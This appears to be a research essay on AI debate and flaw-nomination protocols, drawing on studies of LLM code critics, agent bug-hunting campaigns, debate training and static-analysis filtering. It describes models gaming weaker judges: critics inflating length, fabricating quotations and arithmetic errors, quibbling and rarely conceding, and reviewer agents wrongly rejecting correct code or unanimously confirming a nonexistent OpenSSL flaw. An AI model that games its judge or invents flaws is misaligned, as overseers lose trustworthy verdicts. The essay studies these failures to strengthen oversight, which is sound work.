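On the 164 tasks of the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 43 correct solutions when asked only for a yes or no, and 120 when it also had to explain and fix the code. The number of buggy solutions it accepted fell from four to zero. The share of correct solutions that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected rose less, from 25.6% to 34.1%. These are old models, and results for current ones in Mahmud's study suggest that the problem has shrunk, but a challenger also has to find and explain a fault.

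Almost half of the explanations for rejecting correct code claimed that the logic was wrong, often without an example that anyone could check. Another 14% relied on requirements not stated in the task.

Making the model reason before it answers may be part of the remedy. Jin and Chen's full prompt put the verdict first, as did Mahmud's default form. When Mahmud moved the reason ahead of the verdict, the accuracy of three weaker models rose by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling them to trace the logic step by step did not help when the verdict still came first. A nomination form should therefore put the quotations and the rule before the question of whether they conflict.

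*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an earlier case of this trade-off in CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques of code. When the researchers made it search harder for problems, it found more real bugs but also reported more that did not exist. They could adjust the balance between the two but not eliminate the trade-off, although people working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

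None of these reviewers faced a defender, and neither Mahmud nor Jin and Chen rewarded models for persuading a judge. Their figures show how often a model claims a flaw in sound code when it isn't rewarded for doing so. A challenger that earns points for every accepted nomination has more reason to make such claims, but the defender can rebut them and the judge can reject them.

### A vulnerability that did not exist

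Several reviewers can fail together if they make the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day campaign in which language-model agents looked for flaws in widely used software and standards. The agents reported a Bleichenbacher padding oracle in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. In this kind of flaw, a program's responses to altered messages reveal whether the decrypted text has the right format. An attacker who sends enough altered messages can use the responses to work out the original message.

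Ten agents assigned to review the finding all confirmed it, including a stronger model acting as arbiter. They were part of a campaign of more than 80 agents, and elsewhere in the paper Agarwal writes that all of those agents endorsed the finding. Then a separate agent that had seen none of the discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The program returned identical values for the two cases that used wrong keys, so an attacker could not have told them apart.

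The agents described two steps of the program correctly but were wrong about how the steps relate. They assumed that whenever the format was valid, the program had recovered the real key. This is true of the original message, but an altered message that happens to have a valid format yields a wrong key. A later integrity check then fails, just as it does when the format is invalid.

If ten reviewers each independently had a 10% chance of accepting a false claim, all ten would accept it once in ten billion times (own arithmetic). A shared assumption would explain their agreement much better. In another case from the campaign, three agents read the same specification and all made the same byte-order mistake. Agarwal concludes that unanimity among agents should not by itself raise confidence.

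Bug bounties show what happens when people lose almost nothing by submitting false nominations. A bounty programme pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and someone whose report fails usually loses only the time spent writing it. The project behind the data-transfer tool curl ended its programme on January 31, 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), its founder, Daniel Stenberg, called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". According to Agarwal, AI-generated submissions had pushed the share of reports that the maintainers could confirm below 5%. At that rate, they read at least 19 false reports for every real one.

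Agarwal also cites the Internet Bug Bounty, which the security company HackerOne closed to new submissions on March 27. The cause, according to Agarwal, was a volume of AI-assisted reports too large to sort through. In its notice, HackerOne instead emphasizes that AI-assisted research is finding vulnerabilities faster and more widely, and it mentions the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Real flaws can also overwhelm the people who fix them, so the pause is only weak evidence about invented flaws.

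### Long critiques

A challenger can also win without a convincing flaw by exploiting the judge's habits. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to debate mathematics problems as both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. A weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share.

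In early experiments, Bob's critiques grew much longer during training, and he soon won on almost every problem. The judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for any excess. With these limits, Alice's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained alone with the same judge, and it did not decline with further training. But Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

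Kenton and colleagues point out that the word limit stops Bob from explaining a subtle error in enough depth, even when a longer explanation would help the judge. The problem is worse for relational flaws, because the challenger has to quote at least two units and say how they conflict. A ten-link path through a codebase would not fit in 50 words. A developer could exempt verbatim quotations from the limit, since a program can check them.

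Short critiques could still be dishonest. In the main experiments, Bob sometimes pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of the problem, for example whether a number had to be real. At first he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end of training he rarely did. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but this made no lasting difference because doing so earned him almost no reward, while a false objection had some chance of winning votes.

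When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by taking away its hidden reasoning and most of its visible reasoning, Bob regularly invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The automatic check on a nomination's quotations would have caught the invented quotations, but not the false claims about misreading.

A separate experiment suggests that an inability to recognize correct work wasn't the only reason Bob invented flaws. When the researchers rewarded the same kind of model for labelling solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. In the debates, the model had little reason to use that ability on correct solutions.

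In one variant, Kenton and colleagues told Bob to mislead the weak judge. Bob fabricated arithmetic errors and the judge's verdicts became less accurate, but Alice's accuracy still improved about as much in training as before, possibly because fabricated objections lower the reward for right and wrong answers alike, so right answers still earn more on average. A developer who wants a better author may therefore be able to tolerate some false nominations, but someone who needs an accurate verdict on whether a particular novel or codebase is sound cannot.

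### Limiting the number of nominations

The simplest defence against repeated attempts is to allow only a few. If each nomination has a 2% chance of fooling the judge, g is 2% for one nomination and 33% for 20. But a strict limit also lets real flaws through, since a challenger often has several candidates and can't tell which is real.

Suppose one novel in ten is flawed, and in each flawed novel the challenger finds three suspicious pairs, one of which is a true contradiction. Suppose also that the judge accepts a true contradiction 90% of the time. The limits then compare as follows (our own arithmetic, ignoring false acceptances in flawed novels).

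| Nominations allowed | Flawed novels exposed | Sound novels condemned | Share of condemned novels that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 63% |
| 3 | 90% | 6% | 63% |
| 20 | 90% | 33% | 23% |

Allowing three nominations instead of one triples the number of flawed novels caught, and verdicts that a novel is flawed are no less reliable. Allowing another 17 adds only false alarms. The limit should therefore be set where further candidates are unlikely to be real contradictions. Developers could estimate that point by planting contradictions and seeing how far down its list the challenger tends to place them.

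A limit on nominations does not prevent the judge's worst mistakes, because a challenger that knows which of the 125 misleading pairs will fool the judge needs only one nomination to condemn the novel.

### Tests and other proofs that run

For software, the challenger can submit a test that the program fails. The judge then doesn't have to follow the argument for why the flaw exists, and a persuasive style doesn't help the challenger. After the OpenSSL mistake, Agarwal required such a check for security findings before disclosure. Jin and Chen propose something similar for reviewers that also suggest a fix. They run both the original and fixed code against tests for evidence of whether the alleged fault was real.

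A failing test can be misleading. In Agarwal's campaign, an agent wrote a program to show that the encryption library wolfSSL leaked information, but the program only detected a value it had computed itself, so its result did not show a leak. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of correct and buggy modules in which the buggy version failed a simulation. Six of the buggy versions turned out to work exactly like the correct ones and failed only because of quirks in how the simulator handles time. Before he removed them, these six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had supposedly missed. The judge therefore has to check that the test measures the program's behaviour and that the expected result follows from the specification.

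Some real flaws are also hard to demonstrate, for example because they appear only on particular hardware or need a large, expensive setup. Agarwal's agents rented cloud machines for some of these cases, and a finding with a strong argument but no working test could go forward provisionally. Without this exception, the challenger would be unable to report flaws that it could explain but not trigger.

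The builder's plan also allows an executable proof if it comes as a table. For a novel, a program can perhaps show that two dates differ, but judging whether two passages contradict each other usually requires reading them.

### Independent refuters

Another option is to have a separate model try to disprove each nomination before the judge sees it. The defender already has this job, but it denies every flaw, so the judge learns little from its denials. The judge learns more from a refuter that gains nothing from defending the artifact.

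Suppose a refuter removes 80% of the false nominations that would have fooled the judge, and 10% of the true ones. Then g falls from 10% to 2%, and r × s falls from 72% to 65%. If 10% of artifacts are flawed, the share of condemned artifacts that are flawed rises from 44% to 78% (own arithmetic).

Agarwal's method uses several refuters in stages. Some see only the claim, so that the original agent's argument can't anchor their reading. A later stage uses a model from a different developer. By his count, the process eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. The other developer's model removed only about five, but those had survived every earlier reviewer. In one campaign, it also found mistakes in three of 19 proposed fixes that the first family of models had approved.

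These results come from one person, who changed the method as he went and did not test its parts separately. He also didn't measure how many real flaws the refuters rejected. In at least one case, they unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a library for handling colour in images, arguing that an attacker would need to deliver a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, told to look for a way to make the attack practical, found that 4.8 kilobytes was enough. The flaw later received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

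Refuters from the same model family as the challenger may share its mistakes, as the ten OpenSSL reviewers did. Using unrelated models costs more, and they are independent only to some degree.

Letting the author reply can also help. When Kenton and colleagues let Alice answer Bob's critique, the weakened judge stayed accurate for longer, and Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and no reply. The reply didn't help with the stronger judge. Alice also used her reply for showmanship, including bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob, but the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had without her reply.

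### Paying to choose

Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a little of their score to choose the next topic. This penalty could discourage careless nominations, but they introduced it because a dishonest debater could otherwise keep the debate going forever by returning to the same question whenever it got to choose. At the end of each round, both debaters said whether they would give up the points. If only one was willing, that debater chose, and if both were, one was picked at random to choose. If neither was willing, the debate ended.

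With a charge of f points per nomination, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance multiplied by the reward exceeds f. If the reward is one point and the charge is 0.05, a false nomination with a 2% chance of acceptance loses an average of 0.03 points compared with staying silent, and twenty of them lose an average of 0.6 points (own arithmetic).

The charge applies to true nominations too, so a large one would undo the incentive to search. It would take a charge of 0.75 points to deter every nomination with less than a 75% chance of acceptance, and a challenger that found and proved a real flaw would then keep only a quarter of its reward.

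### Penalties for rejected nominations

A penalty that applies only when the judge rejects the nomination avoids this problem. Let the challenger gain G points if the judge accepts and lose C points if the judge rejects, with nothing for silence. If it expects the judge to accept with probability p, a nomination earns on average

pG − (1 − p)C.

This is positive only when p exceeds C/(G + C). With G = 1 and C = 3, the threshold is 75%, and a true nomination that the judge accepts still earns the full point.

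The drawback is that challengers don't report flaws that are only probable. A challenger that considers a flaw 60% likely would lose an average of 0.6 points by mentioning it, even if the judge always rules correctly. Yet the developer of a bank's software would certainly want to hear about a back door that was 60% likely to exist.

The penalty should therefore depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a real flaw does ten times as much harm as investigating a false one, an investigation is worthwhile whenever the probability of a flaw is above 1/11, or about 9%. With G = 1, a penalty of C = 0.1 gives this threshold (own arithmetic). The developer might prefer a much higher threshold for a novel whose author would have to rewrite three chapters.

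The probability p is the chance that the judge accepts the nomination, which may differ from the chance that the flaw is real. If the judge accepts 90% of true nominations and almost no false ones, a flaw must be about 83% likely to be real for its nomination to reach the 75% threshold. If the judge accepts only 70% of true nominations, the challenger will never nominate anything, even a flaw that is certain to be real. Flaws that are hard to explain would be the first to go unreported. A false nomination with an 80% chance of fooling the judge still earns 0.2 points on average (own arithmetic), so the penalty discourages guesses but does not deter a challenger that has learned the judge's weaknesses.

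To avoid complete silence about uncertain claims, Barnes and Christiano let debaters state probabilities and score them with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater expects to do best by stating what it actually believes. One such rule gives the challenger the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the judge's verdict. A challenger that is 60% sure then averages −0.67 if it says 60%, and −1.85 if it exaggerates to 99% (own arithmetic). The developer learns of the possible back door and gets an honest estimate, but the judge has many more nominations to settle, and the challenger is still predicting the judge's verdict rather than the truth.

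## Whether the judge can check the nominated relation

Penalties and scoring rules affect which flaws a challenger nominates, but the judge still has to decide whether the quoted units conflict. The answer may depend on text that neither debater has quoted yet, or on a chain of steps too long for the judge to follow reliably.

### A third passage

Suppose that in chapter 3 of a novel, Clara tells a police inspector she spent all of March in Lisbon, and in chapter 9 she signs a hotel register in Vienna on 10 March. The passages contradict each other only if Clara told the truth. If she lied, the author wants readers to notice the clash. Similarly, a man whose funeral takes place in chapter 4 can order dinner in chapter 6 if chapter 6 is a flashback to ten years earlier.

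In code, a challenger might quote a function that reads a customer's email address from a saved file, along with documentation saying that old files have no email field. The program looks certain to crash on an old file, unless an earlier line rejects every file older than version 2.

The defender can answer each of these nominations with a counter-nomination. An exchange about Clara might go as follows (an invented example).

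1. The challenger nominates chapters 3 and 9, under the rule that nobody can be in two cities at once.
2. The defender names chapter 14, where Clara admits to her sister that she lied to the inspector about March.
3. The challenger names chapter 5, which shows Clara on a balcony in Lisbon on 10 March. The narrator describes this scene, so her lie to the inspector doesn't seem to explain it.
4. The defender names the end of chapter 4, where the inspector asks Clara to describe her month and she begins to talk. Chapter 5 is the story she told him.
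5. The challenger has no further passage to name, and the judge rejects the nomination.

The judge has read five passages, in about four minutes (own arithmetic). A judge who stopped after step 1 or step 3 would probably have condemned the novel.

The defender's search is easier than the challenger's was, because once the challenger has named two of the 500 passages, the defender has only 498 others to consider, compared with the 124,750 pairs the challenger started with. But if the explanation requires reading two further passages together, the defender must search 123,753 combinations (own arithmetic) and may miss it.

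### When the exchange ends

Under the rules Barnes and colleagues tried, a debater must concede or challenge each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the debater's own argument, and a challenged one can become the subject of the next round. The debate stops when no challenged objection remains, which can happen because a debater has nothing more to name, or after a fixed number of rounds. The judge then decides who won the final round and reads the earlier ones only for context.

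If every reply has to name a new passage, the exchange must eventually end, but a 500-passage novel would still allow hundreds of replies. A limit on replies solves this but creates a smaller problem, because the last speaker can name a passage that the opponent can't answer. The judge should therefore read that passage as critically as the others, instead of assuming it is right because nobody objected. If the challenger replies by raising a separate conflict, that should count as a new nomination. Otherwise, a losing challenger could prolong the exchange by changing the subject.

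A concession is also hard to interpret. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that a conceded objection was more likely than not to be valid, and that nobody had left an obvious objection unmade, though they were fairly sure that this was wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success. The opponent has a reason to challenge the objection only if doing so improves their own chances, so an opponent who is comfortably ahead might concede a false objection on a minor point to avoid the risk of arguing about it.

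### Paths with many links

Some nominations are hard to check because they are long, even when the judge has all the relevant text. Suppose a challenger nominates a path of ten links through a program, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each link. The judge gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Since one rejected link is enough to reject the path, the judge rejects about 40% of true paths.

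As paths get longer, the judge rejects more of the true ones without accepting more of the false ones. If one of the ten links is broken, the judge accepts the path only if it misses that link and approves the other nine, which happens about 3% of the time, compared with 5% for a broken link on its own. With twenty links, the judge would accept only 36% of true paths (own arithmetic).

If the defender has to name the link it denies, the judge takes the other nine links as agreed and checks only that one, so a true path succeeds 95% of the time.

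This improvement assumes that the defender can't predict the judge's mistakes. If the judge consistently misjudges certain links, 40% of ten-link paths contain at least one of them, and a dishonest defender who recognizes it will name it, which brings the confirmation rate back to 60%. Reaching 95% against such a defender would require an error rate of about 0.5% per link (own arithmetic). But the judge has more time for the disputed link, which should reduce the error rate.

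### Halving the path

A defender may be sure that a path ends in the wrong place without knowing which link it disagrees with. If both debaters can say what they believe at each point along the path, a referee can find where they first disagree by repeatedly halving the path.

Suppose a challenger claims that text from a web form passes through ten functions and reaches a database command without being cleaned. The defender agrees that the text starts out raw but claims that it arrives clean. The judge asks both about the text after the fifth function. The challenger says it is raw and the defender says it is clean, so their disagreement began within the first five functions. They agree that the text is raw after the second and third functions, but after the fourth, the challenger says it is raw and the defender says it is clean. The judge then reads the fourth function and decides whether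 it cleans the text.

This took four questions. A path of L links takes log₂(L) questions, rounded up, so a path of a thousand links takes ten and a path of a million takes twenty (own arithmetic).

Blockchain projects already settle disputes like this. A blockchain is a shared ledger on which many computers repeat every calculation, so running a large program there takes a lot of computation. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes a common solution in which outside computers run the program and report the result. If two of them disagree, the blockchain runs a binary search with them to find a step where their records match beforehand and differ afterward. It then runs only that step.

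Each record is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the machine's whole memory. Changing anything in memory changes the fingerprint, and finding two different memories with the same fingerprint is infeasible. A party can also prove what one word of memory contained by supplying a few more fingerprints, so the referee doesn't have to read the rest. *opML* (2024) uses the same procedure for machine-learning models that run outside a blockchain. A dispute over a billion instructions would take 30 rounds (own arithmetic).

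Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a version for AI debate in which only one side has to commit. The debater who defends a program's output states what the program's memory contained halfway through. The opponent chooses which half to question, and the two repeat this on the chosen half until only one step remains. The judge checks that the stated memories are valid and that the step leads from one to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge's computing time grows with the size of the memory and the logarithm of the program's running time.

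Halving is easier for code than for prose because code has smaller intermediate states. A reader can summarize the state of the web form's text in one word, raw or clean. The state of a novel at its midpoint includes what every character knows, owns and believes, so debaters would have to describe it loosely. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could then switch between readings, as in the iceberg argument, and the honest one couldn't tell which half to attack.

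### A broken link that the defender cannot find

Halving also requires each debater to know its own answer at every midpoint. The computers in a blockchain dispute have these answers because each has run the program. A defender who can't follow a false path has to guess at every split, which is no better than picking a link at random.

Rough knowledge may not help either. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters know an exact total but can only estimate the parts. Suppose a program has 1,024 files, and a dishonest debater overstates its number of unsafe calls by eight. The debater adds four to its estimate for each half, two for each quarter and one for each eighth, and by then the exaggeration is smaller than the likely error in anyone's estimates. If it eventually misstates the counts for eight single files, an opponent who guesses at every split ends at a file with a correct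 count more than 99% of the time (own arithmetic).

Barnes ran into the same difficulty while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. An argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, suggested that one jet would go farther. She believed this was wrong because, without friction, it would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but she couldn't find the faulty step.

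A long path that nobody can follow is an obfuscated argument made by the challenger instead of the defender. The judge has no good default for ruling on it. If an unanswered path counts as proven, a challenger can use such paths to condemn sound programs. If the defender only has to say that some link is broken, every long path will fail, even the true ones. The judge can ask the challenger for a shorter path or a test that triggers the flaw, but some real vulnerabilities will have neither.

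### Questioning a saved copy

Even a defender who understands every link can lose track of the argument if the challenger keeps changing what its words mean. Saved-copy cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues used on the iceberg argument, prevents some of this. They illustrate it with a debate in which a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The debater gets five by counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", which counts 5 twice.

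The count of two primes between 5 and 10 is correct if "between" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but 7 is the only prime left. The debater would benefit from choosing a meaning after seeing which part its opponent attacks. To prevent this, the opponent asks a copy of the debater, saved before the attack, what "between" means. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the opponent attacks the count of two.

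The same method could hold the challenger to its meaning of "cleaned" in the web form example, or hold Clara's defender to a statement of what she lied about. Saving a copy of a language model only requires keeping the conversation up to that point and continuing it separately, but this is harder with people. Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two, where one partner sees only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question, but they had not tested this.

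Their rules let a debater ask a copy of its opponent the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This catches an opponent whose answers vary, but it can also hurt an honest one. A debater that misspeaks 5% of the time will give at least one bad answer in ten tries about 40% of the time (own arithmetic). Showing the judge all ten answers would be fairer.

In theory, saved copies extend debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The judge couldn't read such a solution, but the copies' answers commit a debater to every detail, so the opponent can look for the false step by repeatedly halving the section being searched. The proof assumes that the debaters can predict each other's answers. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no stable best strategy, which could make training erratic.

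### Experiments with critics

All of these procedures assume that a judge who is shown the right link or passage will examine it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether weaker models do. A stronger model solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution.

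The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution itself. The table gives the results.

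| Stronger model and judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
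| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, and the changes in the other two were too small to distinguish from chance. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues consider this the more reliable estimate. Where the critic helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

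In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Since these two conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful judges were also more capable models on the whole, and five pairings are too few to rule out general ability as the explanation.

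Before relying on nominations, a developer could test for both conditions by giving the challenger and the judge artifacts with known flaws. The judges that benefited from the critic scored within three points of it. If that holds elsewhere, a judge will gain little from a challenger that can't tell true flaws from false ones.

Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference. Verdicts after the critic's opening statement matched those after the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Counter-nominations might still help when the judge can't see everything. The judges in this experiment could read the whole problem and the whole solution, so the solution's author had no missing third passage to supply. In earlier experiments that Elasky and colleagues review, debate helped most when the judge couldn't see the source text, and part of the benefit seems to have come from debaters'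 quotations.

The tasks were also short, and the critic could agree with the solution and wasn't trained to win debates. Most of its mistakes were approving wrong solutions. A challenger trained to win would be more likely to invent flaws, so these results are little evidence of how judges handle persuasive false nominations.

Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges, who had to choose between two statements. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Debate made the human judges more accurate, but hearing only one side did not. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

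The comparison slightly favours people, because about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic, while the commercial models started at about 85% accuracy or higher and had less room to improve. This difference does not explain why Gemma got worse. Gemma's decline suggests that developers should measure a small model's judgment before using it to save human time.

Even after the debate, 42% of the human verdicts were wrong. A judge of nominations would need to do much better, and should be able to, because they can compare quotations from an artifact directly, while the judges here mostly had to weigh one argument against another. Several judges may also do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the judges discuss the question first did not add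 to their gain from the debate.

### Warnings about paths in code

Software companies have long had to check nominated paths, because static analysis tools produce so many of them. A typical warning identifies one line where a variable may be empty and a later line that would crash the program by using the empty variable. Many of these paths are infeasible. For example, the variable may be empty only when the user is a guest, while the later line runs only when the user is not. A reviewer who notices both conditions has found the equivalent of the defender's third passage.

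Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied such warnings at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Tencent's analyser scans every code change, and people review each warning, then review it again if they consider it false. Five employees interviewed for the study estimated that each review takes about ten minutes. Of the 433 warnings studied, 328 were false. The share of false warnings among everything the analyser flags is probably above 90%, because the study excluded many false warnings that lacked the necessary records.

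When asked simply whether a warning was real, four language models removed only 26–52% of the false warnings. A method called LLM4PFA removed 94–98% of them and kept 75–88% of the real ones by extracting the conditions along each path and having the model work out whether they could all be true at once. Each warning cost no more than 12 cents to check and took about a minute.

With Claude Opus 4, for example, LLM4PFA would leave about 112 of the 433 warnings, of which 92 would be real. At ten minutes each, reviewers would need about 19 hours instead of 72, but the filter would also remove 13 real bugs (own arithmetic). Du and colleagues say that companies expect such a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, so they recommend it as a replacement for only one of the two rounds of human review.

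The models also explain their verdicts, and Du and colleagues say this cuts the time a person needs to validate a warning from about ten minutes to about three. They don't describe how they measured this or report whether faster reviewers made more mistakes. A reviewer who saves time by trusting the explanation is doing what the less successful judges did in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

Long paths were a problem here too. The functions on which every method failed averaged 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than the others in the study. Most of the warnings involved short stretches of code, which partly explains the good results. A path across several modules would be harder to check, and a challenger in a debate, unlike the analyser, would have a stake in whether a reviewer believed it.

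### When the quotations do not settle it

Some relations remain in dispute after the judge has read every relevant passage. Suppose a miser refuses to lend a neighbour money in chapter 2 of a novel and gives away his fortune in chapter 38. The challenger claims that the novel doesn't do enough to explain this change. The defender names three chapters that help explain it, in which the miser falls ill, meets his grandson and pays a stranger's debt. The debaters agree about what happens in all five chapters but disagree about whether those three scenes are enough.

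Reading more won't necessarily help, because two people who have read the whole book may still disagree. Barnes and colleagues wanted physics questions for their debates that had a clearly right answer for anyone who understood the problem, but they found that several promising ones were underspecified, with a reasonable case for another answer. The question about the miser's change of heart may also have more than one reasonable answer. One option, as in the caffeine example, is to ask what share of people would find the change convincing, which does have an answer. But estimating that share would require people who had read the whole novel, which nomination was meant to avoid.

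The choice of passages also matters more when the question is one of degree. The challenger can quote every scene in which the miser is cruel, and the defender can quote every scene in which he is kind. All the quotations are exact, but the judge doesn't know how much of the book either set represents. Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters win by making individually true claims within a misleading framework. Honest debaters did better when they made their own case than when they only attacked such an argument. A defender should therefore be able to offer its own account of the miser's development, with quotations, instead of only answering the challenger's.

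Selection can also mislead a judge whose verdict is correct. In an example from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. The debater also wants the judge to believe that poor maintenance caused the damage, though the cause is not under debate. It can prove its case with accurate evidence chosen to suggest poor maintenance. Similarly, a challenger could quote only one author's chapters to prove that a novel by two authors contains a contradiction. The judge would be right about the contradiction but might wrongly conclude that this author was the careless one.

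The paper analyses this in a model where a debater reports a probability at each step of a computation. The opponent can object only if a report is off by more than a set tolerance, so a debater can shift every report slightly in one direction without much risk of losing. Each shift reveals little about the hidden point, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper measures only the information in the reports. It doesn't measure what a human judge would come to believe, or show that these shifts lead judges to wrong verdicts.

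The proposed remedy lets the opponent object to the average error over many rounds as well as to single reports. Averaging over 100 rounds can reveal a steady shift one tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round (own arithmetic). This works because the judge can compare each reported probability with a correct value. There is no correct value for a choice among true contradictions, so the opponent would have to show the judge some of the contradictions that the challenger left out.

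## What nominations say about the whole artifact

Nominating true contradictions can also mislead the judge about how many others there are. Suppose a challenger nominates ten pairs of passages from a novel and the judge correctly accepts nine. The judge now knows that the novel contains at least nine contradictions, but not how many more. The 90% success rate reflects how well the challenger chose and can't be used to estimate how common contradictions are among the other pairs, because the challenger picked these ten because they looked contradictory.

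The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of US public companies. Under its standard *AS 1105*, an auditor can test every item, select specific items, such as suspicious ones, or draw a sample. Results for specifically selected items "cannot be projected to the entire population". *Audit Sampling* (Ang, 2013) gives the example of an auditor who tests only sales above S$10,000 and so has no evidence about the remaining sales.

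An auditor can project results from a sample if every item had a chance of selection. In an example from the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor tests 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects $60,000 for all 1,000.

A nomination can still change what the judge expects of the rest. Under the same standard, fraud ordinarily calls for a broader rethink by auditors than an error does. If a challenger exposes a back door that a programmer hid on purpose, the judge has reason to distrust that programmer's other code, but still doesn't know how much of it is bad.

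### Projecting from random pairs

If a judge checks 300 random pairs from the 500-passage novel and finds no contradiction, the judge can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pairs are contradictory. The novel could still contain more than 1,200 contradictory pairs (own arithmetic). The sample is evidence that contradictions are rare, but almost no evidence that there are none.

The judge's mistakes limit the claim further. A judge who recognizes only 60% of contradictions can rule out a contradiction rate of about 1.7% rather than 1% (own arithmetic). On average, the projection would also include the roughly 125 consistent pairs that the judge mistook for contradictions in the earlier example. The PCAOB calls this kind of problem nonsampling risk because it would remain even if the auditor examined every item.

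The amount of reading also limits sampling. At 400 words a pair, 300 separate pairs come to 120,000 words, more than the whole 100,000-word novel. The judge could get 300 pairs with less reading by comparing 25 random passages with one another, but this estimates a rate less reliably because the pairs share passages. Suppose one bad passage contradicts all 499 others, so that 0.4% of pairs are contradictory. Separate pairs would reveal at least one contradiction 70% of the time. The 25 passages would include the bad one only 5% of the time, and the judge would then see contradictions in 8% of the pairs. Otherwise it would see none, so any single estimate would be badly wrong even though the average over many samples is right (own arithmetic).

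### What silence shows

Suppose a judge thinks a novel is 50% likely to be sound, and then the debate ends without a successful nomination. How far this should reassure the judge depends on r × s, the chance that the debate would have exposed a flaw. If r × s is 0.72 and the judge never accepts a false nomination, a sound novel always produces this outcome and a flawed one produces it 28% of the time. The probability that the novel is sound is therefore

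0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28) = 78%.

With a blind challenger, r is 1 in 124,750, and the probability rises only from 50% to 50.0002% (own arithmetic). The two debates may look identical to the judge, who sees no accepted nomination in either.

The result also depends on how likely the judge thought the novel was to be sound beforehand. With r × s still at 0.72, an estimate of 90% rises to 97%, and an estimate of 10% rises to 28%. Raising 50% to 95% would require an r × s of about 0.95. Three challengers with an r × s of 0.72 each could raise 50% to 98% if their failures were independent. If all three miss the same flaws, the result is 78%, the same as with one challenger (own arithmetic).

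Silence may also mean that the challenger found probable flaws but kept quiet to avoid a penalty.

Tests on whole repositories suggest that a challenger's failure to name a bug is often weak evidence that the code has none. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of 20 software projects from January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs in them that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. AI agents searched the snapshots without access to the later fixes. Agents that audited a whole repository at once found less than 1% of these bugs. Splitting each repository into small groups of files, with a separate session for each group, raised the share roughly tenfold, and the best run found 20.8%.

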